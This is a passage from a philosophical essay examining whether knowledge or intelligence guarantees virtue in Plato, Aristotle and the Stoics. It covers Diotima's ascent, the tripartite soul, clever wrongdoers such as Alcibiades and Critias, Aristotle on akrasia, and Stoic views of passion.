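In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares the soul to a winged chariot team. He says that the divine is beautiful, wise and good, and that these qualities feed the soul's wings, while ugliness and evil wither them (246d–e). He says "wise" where the later formula of truth, goodness and beauty has "true", though in the same story the souls strain to see a "plain of truth" (248b). The passage supports the view that the three words apply to the same divine beings, but it doesn't follow that the qualities are identical, since a day can be both long and warm even though length and warmth are different things. A few pages later, Socrates separates the qualities by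 saying that justice and temperance have no brightness in their earthly likenesses and that wisdom is invisible to the eye, so only beauty shines clearly enough for us to see it (250b–d).

The *Philebus* comes closest to the later formula of the true, the good and the beautiful. Socrates and Protarchus have agreed that the best human life is a mixture of pleasure and intelligence, and they want to know what makes the mixture good. Socrates insists that it must include truth (64b). He then says that any mixture without measure and proportion ruins itself, and that measure and proportion are beauty and virtue everywhere. If they cannot capture the good in one idea, he says, they can capture it in three, "beauty, proportion, and truth", and treat these together as the cause of the mixture's goodness (64e–65a).

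Goodness is not one of the three in the *Philebus*, because it is what Socrates and Protarchus are trying to find. The dependence also seems reversed, since the Good causes truth in the *Republic*, while here truth and beauty help to make something good. The two passages needn't conflict, because they answer different questions. In the *Republic* Socrates asks what makes anything knowable, and in the *Philebus* he asks what makes a human life good. Truth and proportion could make a life good even if their own worth came from something higher.

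Socrates finishes by ranking what is good in a human life (66a–c). Measure comes first, then what is proportionate and beautiful. Intelligence is well above pleasure but only third, even though he has just said that it is either the same as truth or the thing most like it (65d). So even in the passage that best suits the modern claim, intelligence is not the highest good.

### From one body to Beauty itself

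None of these connections shows that someone who grasps one of the three will go on to grasp the others. For that, Plato offers the ascent that Diotima describes in the *Symposium* (210a–212a). She says that a lover with a good guide will pass through these stages:

1. One beautiful body. The lover falls for one person, and love prompts him to say beautiful things.
2. All beautiful bodies. He notices that the beauty of one body is akin to the beauty of any other, thinks it foolish to treat them as different, and becomes less obsessed with one.
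3. Souls. He comes to value a beautiful soul above a beautiful body, so that a good person with modest looks is enough for him, and he looks for things to say that will make the young better.
4. Practices and laws. This forces him to look at the customs people live by, and he sees that the beauty in all of them is related.
5. Kinds of knowledge. His guide leads him on to the sciences. Looking at beauty in general, he stops being a slave to one boy or one custom, and he produces philosophy.
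6. Beauty itself. He suddenly sees something that never begins or ends, is not beautiful in one respect and ugly in another, and stays the same while beautiful things come and go.

Diotima says that a person in contact with Beauty itself will give birth to true virtue, not images of virtue, because he is in contact with the truth (212a).

Different things move the lover from one stage to the next. He reaches stage 2 by noticing a similarity, which an intelligent person should be good at, but noticing it doesn't explain why his feelings change. A father may realize that his daughter's laugh is much like other children's without loving those children more. When the lover moves on to souls, Diotima ranks their beauty above that of bodies but gives no reason. He turns to laws because he wants to improve someone, so he has a moral concern well before he sees Beauty itself. His guide then leads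 him to the sciences, and the last step happens to him once he is strong enough.

So intelligence helps, but the lover also needs desire, some prior goodwill and a teacher. Paul Woodruff writes in *Learning through Love* (2023) that scholars have debated whether the process is rational, non-rational or both. Diotima doubts that Socrates could follow her to the end (210a).

It also matters what Diotima means by images of virtue. Earlier she praised poets such as Homer and lawgivers such as Solon for the virtue they brought into the world (209a–e). Obdrzalek argues that Plato means us to see them as deficient. She says they pursue virtue for undying fame and, like the statesmen of the *Meno*, have correct opinions about virtue but no knowledge of it. If Obdrzalek is right, the ascent offers a solution to the problem Socrates raised with the road to Larissa, since a person who had seen Beauty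 itself would no longer depend on opinions he might lose.

### Why Beauty should lead to virtue

Diotima says that the sight of Beauty produces virtue. Scholars explain this differently depending on how they think Beauty is related to the Good.

Lloyd Gerson, in *A Platonic Reading of Plato's Symposium*, thinks the lover's ascent makes no sense if Beauty is a separate Form. A beautiful face would then be as much a case of beauty as a beautiful law, and the lover would have no reason to climb from one to the other. Gerson follows Plotinus, a philosopher of the third century AD, in taking beauty to be the Good in its attractive aspect. The two are inseparable but not strictly identical, because there is more to goodness than being attractive. People will settle for what merely seems beautiful, but nobody is content with what merely seems good (*Republic* 505d). So a lover who realizes he has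 wanted the Good all along won't be satisfied with anything lower. At the top of the ascent he knows all the Forms in the light of the Good, and Gerson says whoever has this knowledge has true virtue.

Another scholar, R. E. Allen, goes further and treats beauty and the good in the *Symposium* as equivalent, because he thinks the dialogue anticipates the *Republic*. Gerson replies that this equivalence isn't in the passages Allen relies on. In one of them, Beauty itself and the Good itself merely appear together.

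Lear grants that beautiful things and good things may be the same, and that their beauty depends on their goodness. In the *Republic* (601d), Socrates says that the beauty of any tool, animal or action relates to its use, which recalls the dung basket in Xenophon. But she insists that we respond differently to goodness and beauty. We want things because we think they are good, whereas beauty catches our attention because a beautiful thing seems complete in itself and unaffected by time. That would explain why beauty stirs lovers, who want to have the good for ever.

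Obdrzalek thinks that Beauty is the real goal of the ascent and that the talk of possessing the good was a detour. On her reading, the lover changes because he becomes absorbed in something far better than himself and stops thinking about his own needs. She notices that virtue gets only one sentence at the end, which seems "almost tacked on". She accepts that her reading makes Plato austere. Diotima lists beautiful boys with gold and clothes (211d) as things the lover will no longer care about. *The Virtues of Platonic Love* reports the common complaint that individuals become rungs on a ladder, but argues that Plato deserves more credit.

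Gerson's reading suits the modern claim best, because he argues that the pursuit of beauty, properly understood, leads to the Good. But his conclusion that the lover becomes virtuous depends on the claim that the relevant knowledge always comes with virtue, which is what a sceptic doubts. He also combines several dialogues, because he thinks nothing else makes sense of Diotima's speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even comparing dialogues is not a safe way to recover Plato's views. On Obdrzalek's reading, the lover does become less selfish, but that is only part of being good, since someone who no longer wants what other people have won't rob them but may not help them either.

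### How knowledge is supposed to change the knower

In the *Republic*, Socrates describes two ways in which the pursuit of truth improves a person. One is by weakening their other desires. He says that when someone's desires flow strongly in one direction, they become weaker in others, like a stream diverted into a channel (485d). A person with a strong desire to learn will therefore care less about bodily pleasures and money, and will be temperate (485d–e).

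A strong desire for knowledge seems to weaken other desires in some scholars. This removes motives for wrongdoing, since people often steal and cheat for money or pleasure. But it doesn't make scholars care about others, and the desire for knowledge can also tempt people to do wrong. A collector might steal a manuscript, and a doctor might experiment on patients without their consent. The comparison also assumes that each person has a roughly fixed amount of desire, although some people seem to have strong desires of every kind.

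The other way is imitation. A philosopher looks at things that are eternal and orderly and that neither wrong one another nor suffer wrong, and Plato has Socrates ask whether anyone can help imitating what he admires and lives with. The philosopher will become as orderly and divine as a human being can (500c–d). For Socrates this means becoming just, because he has already argued that justice is a kind of order in the soul (443c–e).

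People do pick up the manners of those they admire, but it is less clear that they would pick up justice from the Forms. The Forms don't wrong one another, but they also have no conflicts to settle, so imitating them may not teach someone to be fair to a neighbour who has built a fence on his land. Socrates also says that the philosopher will shape other people's characters if "some compulsion" makes him do so (500d), which suggests that admiring the Forms doesn't make him want to.

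Both mechanisms depend on love. Someone who studies chemistry to get rich hasn't diverted the stream of his desire, which still flows toward money. A doctor can study cholera for thirty years without coming to resemble it, because she doesn't admire it. Plato knew that not everyone has the love he describes. Diotima says that the gods don't seek wisdom because they have it, and that the ignorant don't seek it because they are satisfied with themselves (204a). Neither mechanism would work on a mind that gathered knowledge for some other purpose and never felt the lack of wisdom.

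Plato could reply that such a mind would never reach the Good. Socrates says the true lover of learning keeps going because his passion doesn't fail until he has grasped what each thing really is (490a–b). This is plausible for human beings, because few people would study until they were fifty for something they didn't care about. But on this account, love is necessary because the work is long and hard. A mind that learned much more easily could do the same work with much less love for it, so greater intelligence would weaken this reply.

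A defender might say instead that nobody can see the Good without being drawn to it. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates gives a reason to think every human being can feel that attraction. He says that a soul that had never seen the truth could not have entered a human body (249b), and that the sight of beauty on earth reminds the soul of what it once saw (249d). His story is about human souls, and a mind that had never seen the truth would have nothing to be reminded of.

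## Plato on clever people who do wrong

Plato knew very able people who never seemed to feel that they lacked wisdom, and in the *Republic* he describes how such people use their ability. The description comes after the story of the cave, in which prisoners have been chained facing a wall since childhood and think the shadows on it are the whole of reality. Someone frees one of them, makes him turn round and drags him up into the daylight, where he slowly learns to look at real things and finally at the sun, which stands for the Form of the Good.

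The prisoners in Plato's cave give prizes to whoever is quickest at making out the shadows and best at remembering which usually come first, later or together, and so at predicting the next one (516c–d). A clever prisoner can win by learning and reasoning well, but he is still facing the wall, and getting better at predicting shadows wouldn't turn him round.

### Turning the soul

Plato's Socrates says some teachers claim to put knowledge into a soul, like sight into blind eyes. He replies that every soul already has the power to understand, and that education is the art of turning that power the right way (518b–d). He compares it to an eye that can't turn from darkness to light unless the whole body turns too. Similarly, people can't redirect their understanding without also redirecting their desires. Habit and practice can produce the other virtues, but the power of thought is never lost,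 and it becomes useful or harmful depending on its direction (518d–519a).

As evidence, Socrates points to a type of person Glaucon has met, whom people call bad but smart. Such a man has a small soul but keen sight. Because he uses it for bad ends, he does more harm the more sharply he sees (519a). Socrates says that greed and gluttony hang on the soul like lead weights and pull its gaze downwards. If someone had knocked these weights off in childhood, the same man would have seen higher things as sharply as he now sees his own advantage (519a–b).

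So the clever rogue doesn't need more intelligence. Shorey, in his notes on the passage, takes Plato to mean that training can give people ordinary decency, but that how intelligent they are is fixed by nature. Plato thinks even a sharp observer may not notice that he is facing the wrong way, because people look hardest at what already interests them. He explains why with a new account of the soul.

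### Thirst, anger and the corpses

Earlier in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the soul has more than one part:

1. The same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing (436b).
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites (437b–c).
3. Thirst, simply as thirst, is a desire for drink, and not for good drink (437d–439a).
4. Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink (439c).
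5. So whatever pulls them towards the drink is different from whatever holds them back. Reasoning holds them back, and appetite pulls them on (439c–d).

The qualifications in 1 deal with apparent counterexamples. A spinning top seems to move and stand still at once, but its axis stands still while its edge goes round. An archer pushes and pulls his bow at once, but with different hands.

Plato departs from the *Meno* at step 3. Socrates expects someone to object that all men desire good things, so thirst must be for good drink (438a). He told Meno something very close to this himself. He now answers that a desire in itself is simply for its object, so thirst is for drink, whether good or not. A thirsty man can therefore want a drink without thinking that it would do him good.

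The argument may divide the soul into too many parts. A bather on a hot day wants to get into the sea and also shrinks from the cold water. Both feelings seem to belong to appetite, so by the same reasoning appetite would need parts of its own. Plato could accept this, since he needs only the division between desires that depend on a judgement about what is best and desires that don't.

Plato uses a story to argue for a third part of the soul, spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. Leontius was walking up from the port of Athens when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. For a while he resisted and covered his face, but then he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and told his eyes to take their fill of "the fine spectacle" (439e–440a). Leontius means "fine" (*kalon*) bitterly. Plato concludes that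 anger and appetite must be different, because a man can be angry with his own appetite. Anger is not reason either, because small children get angry before they can reason (441a–b).

### How this changes the Socratic account of error

Socrates' reply that the drinker changes his mind at the bar doesn't fit Leontius very well. Leontius curses his eyes as he gives in and looks, which suggests that he still thinks it wrong to look. If so, he is a counterexample to Socrates' claim that nobody acts against what he *thinks* is better, though not clearly to the claim that nobody acts against *knowledge*, because nothing in the story shows that he knows looking is wrong.

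Plato also changes his mind about measurement. In the *Protagoras*, skill in measuring is supposed to take away the power of appearances. In Book 10 of the *Republic* (602c–603a), Socrates says that a straight stick still looks bent in water after we have measured it, and he infers that the part of us that accepts the appearance is not the part that measures. Similarly, part of a drinker could still be drawn to the drink after he has measured tomorrow's pain.

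The new account improves on Socrates' weak argument to Polus that injustice harms the unjust person. Plato now describes injustice as a civil war in the soul, in which a part that ought to serve tries to rule (444b), and compares it to disease in the body. Glaucon agrees that life would not be worth living with a ruined soul (445a–b).

But some wrongdoers seem to have orderly souls. An embezzler may get up early, avoid alcohol and keep meticulous false accounts for twenty years. Plato would say that his reason works hard but doesn't rule. Plato describes a money-lover who makes reason sit at the feet of appetite like a slave and lets it calculate only how to turn a little money into more (553d). Reason rules only when it knows what benefits each part of the soul and the whole (442c). This explains how a person can be both clever and wicked, but it doesn't show that the embezzler is worse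 off, and he might say that he feels perfectly well.

### Did Plato abandon intellectualism or deepen it?

Aristotle and many later readers took the *Protagoras* to deny that weakness of will happens. If that was Plato's own view, he seems to abandon it when he divides the soul into parts. The *Laws*, his last work, provides more evidence that he thought weakness of will possible. Its main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, says that the worst ignorance is to hate what one judges fine and good and love what one judges bad and unjust (689a–b). A man in this state has the right opinion, so telling him the truth won't help. Later the Athenian lists anger and pleasure alongside ignorance as causes of wrongdoing (863b–d).

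Other readers think Plato kept the Socratic doctrine and explained it better. In the *Laws* the Athenian still says that bad people are all bad unwillingly, so no one is unjust willingly (860d). This creates a problem for him as a lawgiver, because every city punishes deliberate wrongs more heavily than accidental ones. He solves it by separating the damage a person does, which may be deliberate, from the injustice in his soul, which nobody would choose to have. In the *Republic* Plato also says that ignorance presides over unjust actions (444a). He allows that pleasure and fear can take away a person's true opinions by a sort of witchcraft (413b–c), which is close to what happens to the drinker in the *Protagoras*.

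According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato may have seen in the early dialogues that virtue involves feelings as well as knowledge, without yet knowing how to combine them. In the *Laches*, for example, one general defines courage as steadfastness and another defines it as a kind of knowledge, and neither definition works alone. On this reading, the *Republic* completes the earlier theory.

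Both sides can explain most of this evidence, partly because Plato stretches the word "ignorance". In the *Protagoras* it means misjudging the sizes of pleasures and pains. In the *Laws* it also covers people who judge correctly what is good but feel the wrong way about it. If we call that ignorance, all wrongdoing can still come from ignorance, but better information won't cure this kind.

The real disagreement is about whether appetite could defeat full knowledge of the good, and one passage in the *Laws* seems to count against Socrates. The Athenian says that human nature would push even a man with an expert's grasp of what is best for a city into greed and self-interest if he had absolute power (875b–c). But he adds that someone born, by divine favor, able to manage such power would need no laws, because no law is superior to knowledge (875c–d). So Plato seems to have kept the Socratic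 ideal while losing confidence that anyone would live up to it.

### How the best natures become the worst

Plato also thought that talent brings its own dangers. In Book 6 of the *Republic*, Adeimantus, another of Plato's brothers, complains that most people who study philosophy turn out to be scoundrels. Socrates agrees, and explains that the qualities that suit people for philosophy, including courage, a good memory and quickness in learning, also help to corrupt them (491b, 494b). He compares the gifted to vigorous plants, which suffer more than weak ones from bad soil or the wrong season (491d). He says that great crimes come from strong natures that were badly brought up, because a weak nature never does anything great, whether good or bad (491e, 495b).

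The comparison with plants is only an analogy, and some vigorous plants grow anywhere. Socrates' account of how the corruption happens is more convincing. Crowds in the assembly, the courts and the theatre shout their praise and blame, and a young man soon learns to admire what they admire (492b–c). If he resists, the city can fine him, disenfranchise him or put him to death. Professional teachers are no help, because they only teach the crowd's opinions. Socrates compares them to a keeper who has learned which noises soothe a large animal and calls this wisdom (493a–c).

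A gifted boy also attracts more people who want to use him than a duller boy would. His relatives and fellow citizens see that he will be powerful, so they flatter him early, and he comes to think himself fit to govern Greeks and foreigners (494b–d). If somebody quietly tells him that he has no sense and must work to get it, he will hardly listen. If he does listen, his flatterers will do anything to stop him, including taking his teacher to court (494d–e).

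### Alcibiades and Critias

Shorey thinks Plato was probably thinking of Alcibiades, who was rich, handsome, well born and a brilliant general. In the *Symposium* (216a–c), Alcibiades says that Socrates forces him to admit that he neglects his own faults while he manages the affairs of Athens. He says he can't refute Socrates but gives in to the honours the crowd offers as soon as he leaves him, so he runs away from him with his ears stopped. If Alcibiades is describing himself accurately, he resembles Leontius, except that he gives in to the love of honour.

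Critias, the leader of the Thirty, was a writer as well as a politician, and a cousin of Plato's mother. His regime killed many citizens, yet Plato makes him a speaker in the *Charmides*, a discussion of moderation. Critias proposes that moderation is knowledge of knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Socrates objects that such knowledge would not make anyone's life happy without knowledge of good and bad (174b–e).

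Enemies of Socrates held him responsible for both men. Xenophon quotes an accuser who said that nobody had done Athens so much harm, since Critias was the greediest and most violent of the oligarchs and Alcibiades the most insolent of the democrats (*Memorabilia* 1.2.12). His defence has three main parts:

- They came for the wrong reason. They were ambitious and saw that Socrates could do what he liked with anyone in an argument. If a god had offered them a choice between living as Socrates lived and dying, they would have chosen to die (1.2.14–16).
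- They behaved well while they were with him. Xenophon says that he gave them the strength to master their bad desires. Afterwards Critias fell in with lawless men in Thessaly, while admirers and easy success spoiled Alcibiades, like an athlete who wins without effort and stops training (1.2.24).
- Socrates did rebuke them. When Critias was pursuing a youth named Euthydemus, Socrates said in front of others that he wanted to rub against the boy like a pig against a stone. *Xenophon's Socratic Memorabilia, Book I* (2014), a blog post on the work, picks out this quarrel as one of the most interesting passages in the book (1.2.29–30).

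Xenophon admired Socrates and was writing to clear his name, so we should be cautious about his claim that the two men behaved well in Socrates' company. His defence also weakens Socrates' theory of virtue. Xenophon says that many self-styled philosophers think a just man can never become unjust, and he disagrees, because virtue needs constant exercise as the body does (1.2.19–23). But if a man can lose his virtue by keeping bad company, virtue either isn't knowledge or isn't the secure kind of knowledge that Socrates described.

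### Argument before character

Xenophon also tells a story about what Alcibiades learned. Before he was twenty, Alcibiades asked his guardian Pericles, the leading statesman of Athens, what a law is. Pericles said that it is whatever the people decide and write down. Alcibiades got him to admit that when a tyrant imposes rules without persuading the citizens, he is using force and not law. Then he asked whether the same is true when the majority imposes rules on the rich (1.2.40–46). Xenophon may well have invented the conversation, but the argument is good. Still, Alcibiades seems to want to beat Pericles rather than get an answer.

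In the *Republic*, Plato explains how such arguments can do harm (537d–539d). He imagines a boy who grows up in a rich family, surrounded by flatterers, and discovers as a man that his supposed parents are not his own. While he believed they were his parents, he obeyed them and mostly ignored the flatterers. After the discovery, he stops respecting them and, because he can't find his real parents, does what the flatterers say unless he is unusually decent.

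The supposed parents stand for the beliefs about justice and honour that we grow up with, and the flatterers stand for our pleasures. Someone asks a young man what is honourable and keeps refuting his answers until he thinks that what he called honourable is no more honourable than shameful. He has lost his old beliefs and hasn't found true ones, so he does what he enjoys. Socrates says that the young also treat refutation as a game, and tear at people with arguments as puppies do with their teeth (539b).

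This sounds like a criticism of Socrates, who questioned young men in public and whose admirers imitated him. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought Plato had turned against the method of his early dialogues. Shorey disagrees. He points out that the *Sophist*, which he considers later, is friendlier to arguing with the young, and that Socrates usually speaks more gently to boys in the early dialogues. In any case, Plato now thinks a good argument can make someone worse if it comes at the wrong time, even when the belief it destroys was badly supported.

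### The rulers' training

Plato's remedy is to train character first and to postpone dialectic. The future rulers, who may be women as well as men, go through these stages:

| Age | Stage |
|---|---|
| Childhood | Stories, poetry, music and exercise, with mathematics as play and never under compulsion (376e–412b, 536d–537a) |
| About 17 to 20 | Two or three years of physical training, too tiring to combine with study (537b) |
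| 20 to 30 | The best of them bring their separate mathematical subjects together and learn to see the connections (537b–c) |
| 30 to 35 | After a second selection, dialectic (537d, 539d–e) |
| 35 to 50 | Military command and other public offices, as a test of whether they stand firm (539e–540a) |
| From 50 | Those who have passed every test see the Good, then spend most of their time on philosophy and take turns at ruling (540a–b) |

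Plato says that the early training in music works through habit and gives the young a kind of harmony but no knowledge (522a). Mathematics then starts to turn the mind away from the senses. Socrates explains how with the example of three fingers. Each plainly looks like a finger, so nobody stops to ask what a finger is. But the ring finger looks large beside the little finger and small beside the middle one, and this makes us ask what largeness and smallness are (523c–524c). Mathematics doesn't turn everyone, however. Socrates recommends it for the sake of knowledge and not for buying and selling (525c–d), so a merchant could become very quick at sums without his mind turning away from the senses.

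The selectors look for intelligence, but they also want steadfast, hardworking people who hate being ignorant as much as they hate lying (535a–e). Even so, the graduates would rather go on thinking than govern. Socrates has to remind them that they owe the city for their education, and Glaucon expects them to agree because they are just (520a–e). People who became philosophers on their own in other cities have no such debt. So the graduates' willingness to govern depends partly on their upbringing and sense of fairness, as well as on having seen the Good.

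### What intelligence magnifies

Plato holds that intelligence increases the good or harm a person does, depending on what their soul is turned towards. For example, if upbringing determines whether people do good or harm, a very able person might do 10 units of either, and a less able person only 2.

| Share with a good upbringing | Average for the very able | Average for the less able |
|---|---|---|
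| 70% | +4 | +0.8 |
| 30% | −4 | −0.8 |

In the first city, cleverer people are better on average, so an observer might conclude that intelligence improves character. In the second, they are worse on average, although intelligence works the same way in both. The weak form of the modern claim, that intelligence tends to improve values, could therefore seem true in one place and false in another.

Plato thought he lived in the second kind of city. Socrates says that no existing constitution suits the philosophic nature (497b), and that only a few gifted people escape corruption. The figures also present able people too favourably, because they are based on both groups having the same chance of a good upbringing, whereas Plato thinks talent attracts people who corrupt it.

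Plato drew a practical conclusion from this in the *Laws*. The Athenian says that complete ignorance of a subject is not the greatest evil, and that wide learning with a bad upbringing does much more harm (819a). He says the city should give no power to people who hate what they judge to be fine, however well they calculate. It should call people wise if their feelings agree with their correct judgement, even if they can neither read nor swim (689c–d).

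## Aristotle, the Stoics and Augustine on knowing the good and not doing it

Aristotle (384–322 BC) studied under Plato for about twenty years and, like him, thought that able people could be wicked. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes *cleverness*, which is skill in reaching any goal, from *practical wisdom*, which is good judgement about how to live. He argues that a person can be clever without having practical wisdom.

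### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6, Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to do what is needed to hit the target we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble and is mere ruthlessness if the target is bad (1144a23–27). Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) requires cleverness, because good intentions don't achieve much without it, but it also requires good character. Good character gives us the right target, and practical wisdom finds what leads to it (1144a7–9).

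Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the goal, or what is best, is such and such". Wickedness makes us mistaken about these starting points, so only a good person sees the right one (1144a31–36). A clever bad man may work out correctly how to get what he wants, but what he gets will be a great evil (1142b18–20). Being better at calculating wouldn't help him, because his calculations were already correct.

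It is less clear that a bad person can't see the right goal. To win honest people's trust, a confidence trickster has to understand what they value. Aristotle would probably say that the trickster knows what people call good but doesn't see it as something to aim at. That may be true, but then "seeing" the goal includes wanting it, so it is unsurprising that everyone who sees it is good.

The distinction does solve the puzzle of the *Hippias Minor*, where the man who does wrong on purpose seemed better than the man who does it by mistake. Aristotle agrees that in a craft the deliberate mistake is preferable, but says the reverse is true of practical wisdom (1140b22–24). A man who betrays a friend on purpose isn't practically wise, because he has the wrong goal.

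Aristotle also observes that young people can be good at geometry, although nobody thinks they can have practical wisdom (1142a11–20). He reasons that practical wisdom deals with particular cases, which people get to know only through long experience. For example, a man who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light will do worse than a man who only knows that chicken is healthy (1141b18–21). Greater intelligence could help, since a quick learner might need fewer years of experience, but it wouldn't correct a bad starting point.

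In the next chapter of Book 6, Aristotle argues that full virtue requires practical wisdom. Some people are brave or fair from birth, but these qualities can do harm without understanding, just as a strong man who can't see may fall heavily (1144b4–12). He says Socrates was right about this requirement but wrong to think that the virtues simply *are* wisdom (1144b17–21). Socrates took them to be forms of knowledge, whereas Aristotle thinks they involve reason (1144b28–30) and also need desires that agree with it.

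Goodness and practical wisdom each require the other, which seems to make it impossible to start acquiring either. Aristotle answers that people become just through habit, by doing just things (1103a31–b2), which children do at first because adults insist. They acquire the right goals before they can defend them. He says we don't learn our goals through argument, any more than mathematicians learn their first principles that way (1151a15–19).

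### The man and the honey cake

Many people have good goals but fail to act on them. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' denial of weakness of will "plainly contradicts the observed facts" (1145b25–28). Jozef Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, thinks this criticism is milder than it sounds. Socrates accepted that people have the experience they call being overcome by pleasure, but rejected their explanation of it. Müller takes the "facts" to be common opinions about why people give in.

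Aristotle distinguishes the weak-willed man from the self-indulgent man, who thinks he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him. The weak-willed man doesn't think so but pursues it anyway (1146b22–24), and he tends to regret it (1150b30–31). Aristotle compares him to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that has bad laws and uses them (1152a20–24).

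Aristotle doesn't think we can defend Socrates by saying that weak-willed people have only opinions, not knowledge, about what is best, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know (1146b24–30). He instead distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A geometer who is thinking about lunch knows his theorems but isn't using them. In Book 7, Aristotle says it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not against knowledge he has and isn't using (1146b31–35). A person may also know a general rule and not notice that it applies to the case in front of him (1147a1–7).

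Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in an even weaker sense, because he can't use it for the time being. Anger and sexual desire also alter the body, and Aristotle thinks weak-willed people are in a similar condition (1147a10–18).

He then uses a *practical syllogism*, which is reasoning from a general premise and a particular one to an action, to explain what happens. His own example is brief, so suppose instead that a doctor has told a man to avoid sweet things, and the man finds a honey cake on the table.

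| | Reason | Appetite |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | I should not eat sweet things | Sweet things are pleasant |
| Particular premise | This cake is sweet | This cake is sweet |
| Conclusion | I should not eat this cake | He eats it |

The man's appetite conflicts with the rule, and appetite can move his hand. His beliefs don't contradict each other, since a cake can be both pleasant and bad for him (1147a31–b3). While he eats, he either lacks the "last premise" or has it only as a drunk man has the verses of the poet Empedocles, which he can recite without understanding them (1147b9–12).

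Scholars disagree about what the man has lost. If the last premise is "this cake is sweet", Aristotle seems to contradict himself, because he has just said that this belief is active in the man's mind. Mehmet Metin Erginel (2016), in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, replies that *protasis*, the Greek word translated as "premise", can also mean "proposition", and that here it refers to the conclusion, "I should not eat this cake". On this reading, some people never reach the conclusion because they don't deliberate, while others reach it and then lose it. This fits Aristotle's later remark that some weak-willed people fail to deliberate and others fail to stand by what they decided (1150b19–22).

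On the traditional reading, the weak-willed man doesn't realize while he is eating that he is doing wrong. Some recent scholars think he can realize it clearly. Erginel takes a middle position, that some weak-willed people are aware of doing wrong but none is clear-headed about it. He counts 23 uses of the Greek word for ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and finds that all mean some failure of understanding. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, similarly points out that Aristotle describes the ignorance as wearing off and the man as regaining his knowledge (1147b6–7), which means he must have lost it.

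### How much Aristotle concedes

If Erginel and Kraut are right, Aristotle concedes a lot to Socrates. He says himself that the position Socrates wanted to establish seems to follow after all (1147b13–17). In his view, passion disturbs only our perception of the particular case, not knowledge in the strict sense, which is knowledge of general truths. He also holds that a practically wise person is never weak-willed, although a clever person can be (1152a6–11).

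But Aristotle disagrees with Socrates about what causes the failure, and therefore about how to cure it. The drinker in the *Protagoras* misjudges tomorrow's pain, and measuring it correctly would save him. The man with the cake judged correctly before he saw it, and on Müller's reading he doesn't change his mind. His appetite has stopped him using what he knows. More information is therefore unlikely to help him, and Aristotle compares his case to the proverb, "If water chokes you, what can you wash it down with?" (1146a34–35).

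Many people will say that they have eaten cake while thinking clearly that they shouldn't. Aristotle answers that saying so at the time doesn't prove they knew it, since drunks and actors can also say wise things (1147a18–24). This makes his view difficult to test. If nothing people say can show that they knew better, only resisting the cake can, so nobody who eats it could be a counterexample.

Acting against one's own judgement is not always bad. A person with bad goals would do more harm with perfect self-control than if he sometimes lost his nerve. In a play by Sophocles, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus finds lying too painful to go through with it, and Aristotle praises him (1146a18–21). Elena Cagnoli Fiecconi, in *Aristotle on the Structure of Akratic Action*, argues that weakness of will is primarily a failure to act on one's general commitment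 to the right ends, and that only some cases also go against a particular decision. That would explain why Neoptolemus isn't weak-willed, since he abandons a decision but stays committed to the right ends.

### The Stoics: passion as false judgement

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens in about 300 BC, rejected Plato and Aristotle's view that the adult human mind has an irrational part that could defeat reason. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, held that passions are themselves judgements (Diogenes Laertius 7.111).

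Suppose a merchant hears that his ship has sunk, and it strikes him that something terrible has happened. According to the Stoics, if he assents to this impression, he judges that something bad is present and that it is right to be downcast about it, and that judgement is his distress (Cicero, *Tusculan Disputations* 4.14). But they also held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, while wealth, health and even life are neither (Diogenes Laertius 7.101–103). So the merchant's judgement is false. Someone with complete knowledge would never make it, and would have no distress to overcome. Such a person might still turn pale at the news, but the Stoics held that there is no passion until the mind assents (Seneca, *On Anger* 2.2–4).

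This explains how knowledge could guarantee good conduct. People fight their desires because their judgements conflict, so a person whose judgements were all true would have nothing to fight. The Stoics said that people seem to feel two forces at once because a single mind turns back and forth too quickly for them to notice (Plutarch, *On Moral Virtue* 446F–447A). Chrysippus compared a person in a passion to a runner, who can't stop as quickly as someone walking (Galen, *On the Doctrines of Hippocrates and Plato* 4.2). This comparison helps explain the honey cake example, since a man might withdraw his assent and still be unable to stop straight away.

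Medea, who kills her children to punish her husband in Euripides' play, is a harder case. She says that she understands the evil she is about to do but that her passion is stronger than her deliberations (*Medea* 1078–1080). The Stoic teacher Epictetus replied that she thought revenge more advantageous than saving her children, and that she wouldn't have killed them if someone had clearly shown her that she was mistaken (*Discourses* 1.28.7–8). That is possible, but her own words suggest that she could already see her mistake, and Epictetus gives no independent evidence that she couldn't.

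Grief causes the theory more trouble. A widow may still think after ten years that her husband's death was a terrible thing, but grieve much less. If grief were just a judgement, it should last as long as the judgement. Chrysippus noticed this and admitted that it was hard to explain, and the later Stoic Posidonius used it to argue that the soul has irrational powers after all (Galen 4.7). A defender can say that the widow has given up only the second half of the judgement, that it is right to be downcast. But grief usually fades without the mourner seeming to decide that it is no longer appropriate.

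The Stoics' guarantee applies to very few people, because they set the standard for wisdom so high that hardly anybody meets it. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a critic, reports their view that there have been perhaps one or two good men, who are rarer than the phoenix (*On Fate* 28). They considered everyone else both unwise and vicious, however close they were to wisdom, just as a man an arm's length below the surface drowns as surely as one at the bottom of the sea (Plutarch, *On Common Conceptions* 1063A).

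Stoicism therefore supports the strong form of the modern claim, that enough wisdom guarantees goodness, much better than it supports the weak form. The Stoics allowed that people make progress, as a drowning man may rise towards the surface, but they thought that someone who has learned nearly everything is still not virtuous. Their theory gives little reason to expect minds without complete knowledge to behave well.

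### Augustine's divided will

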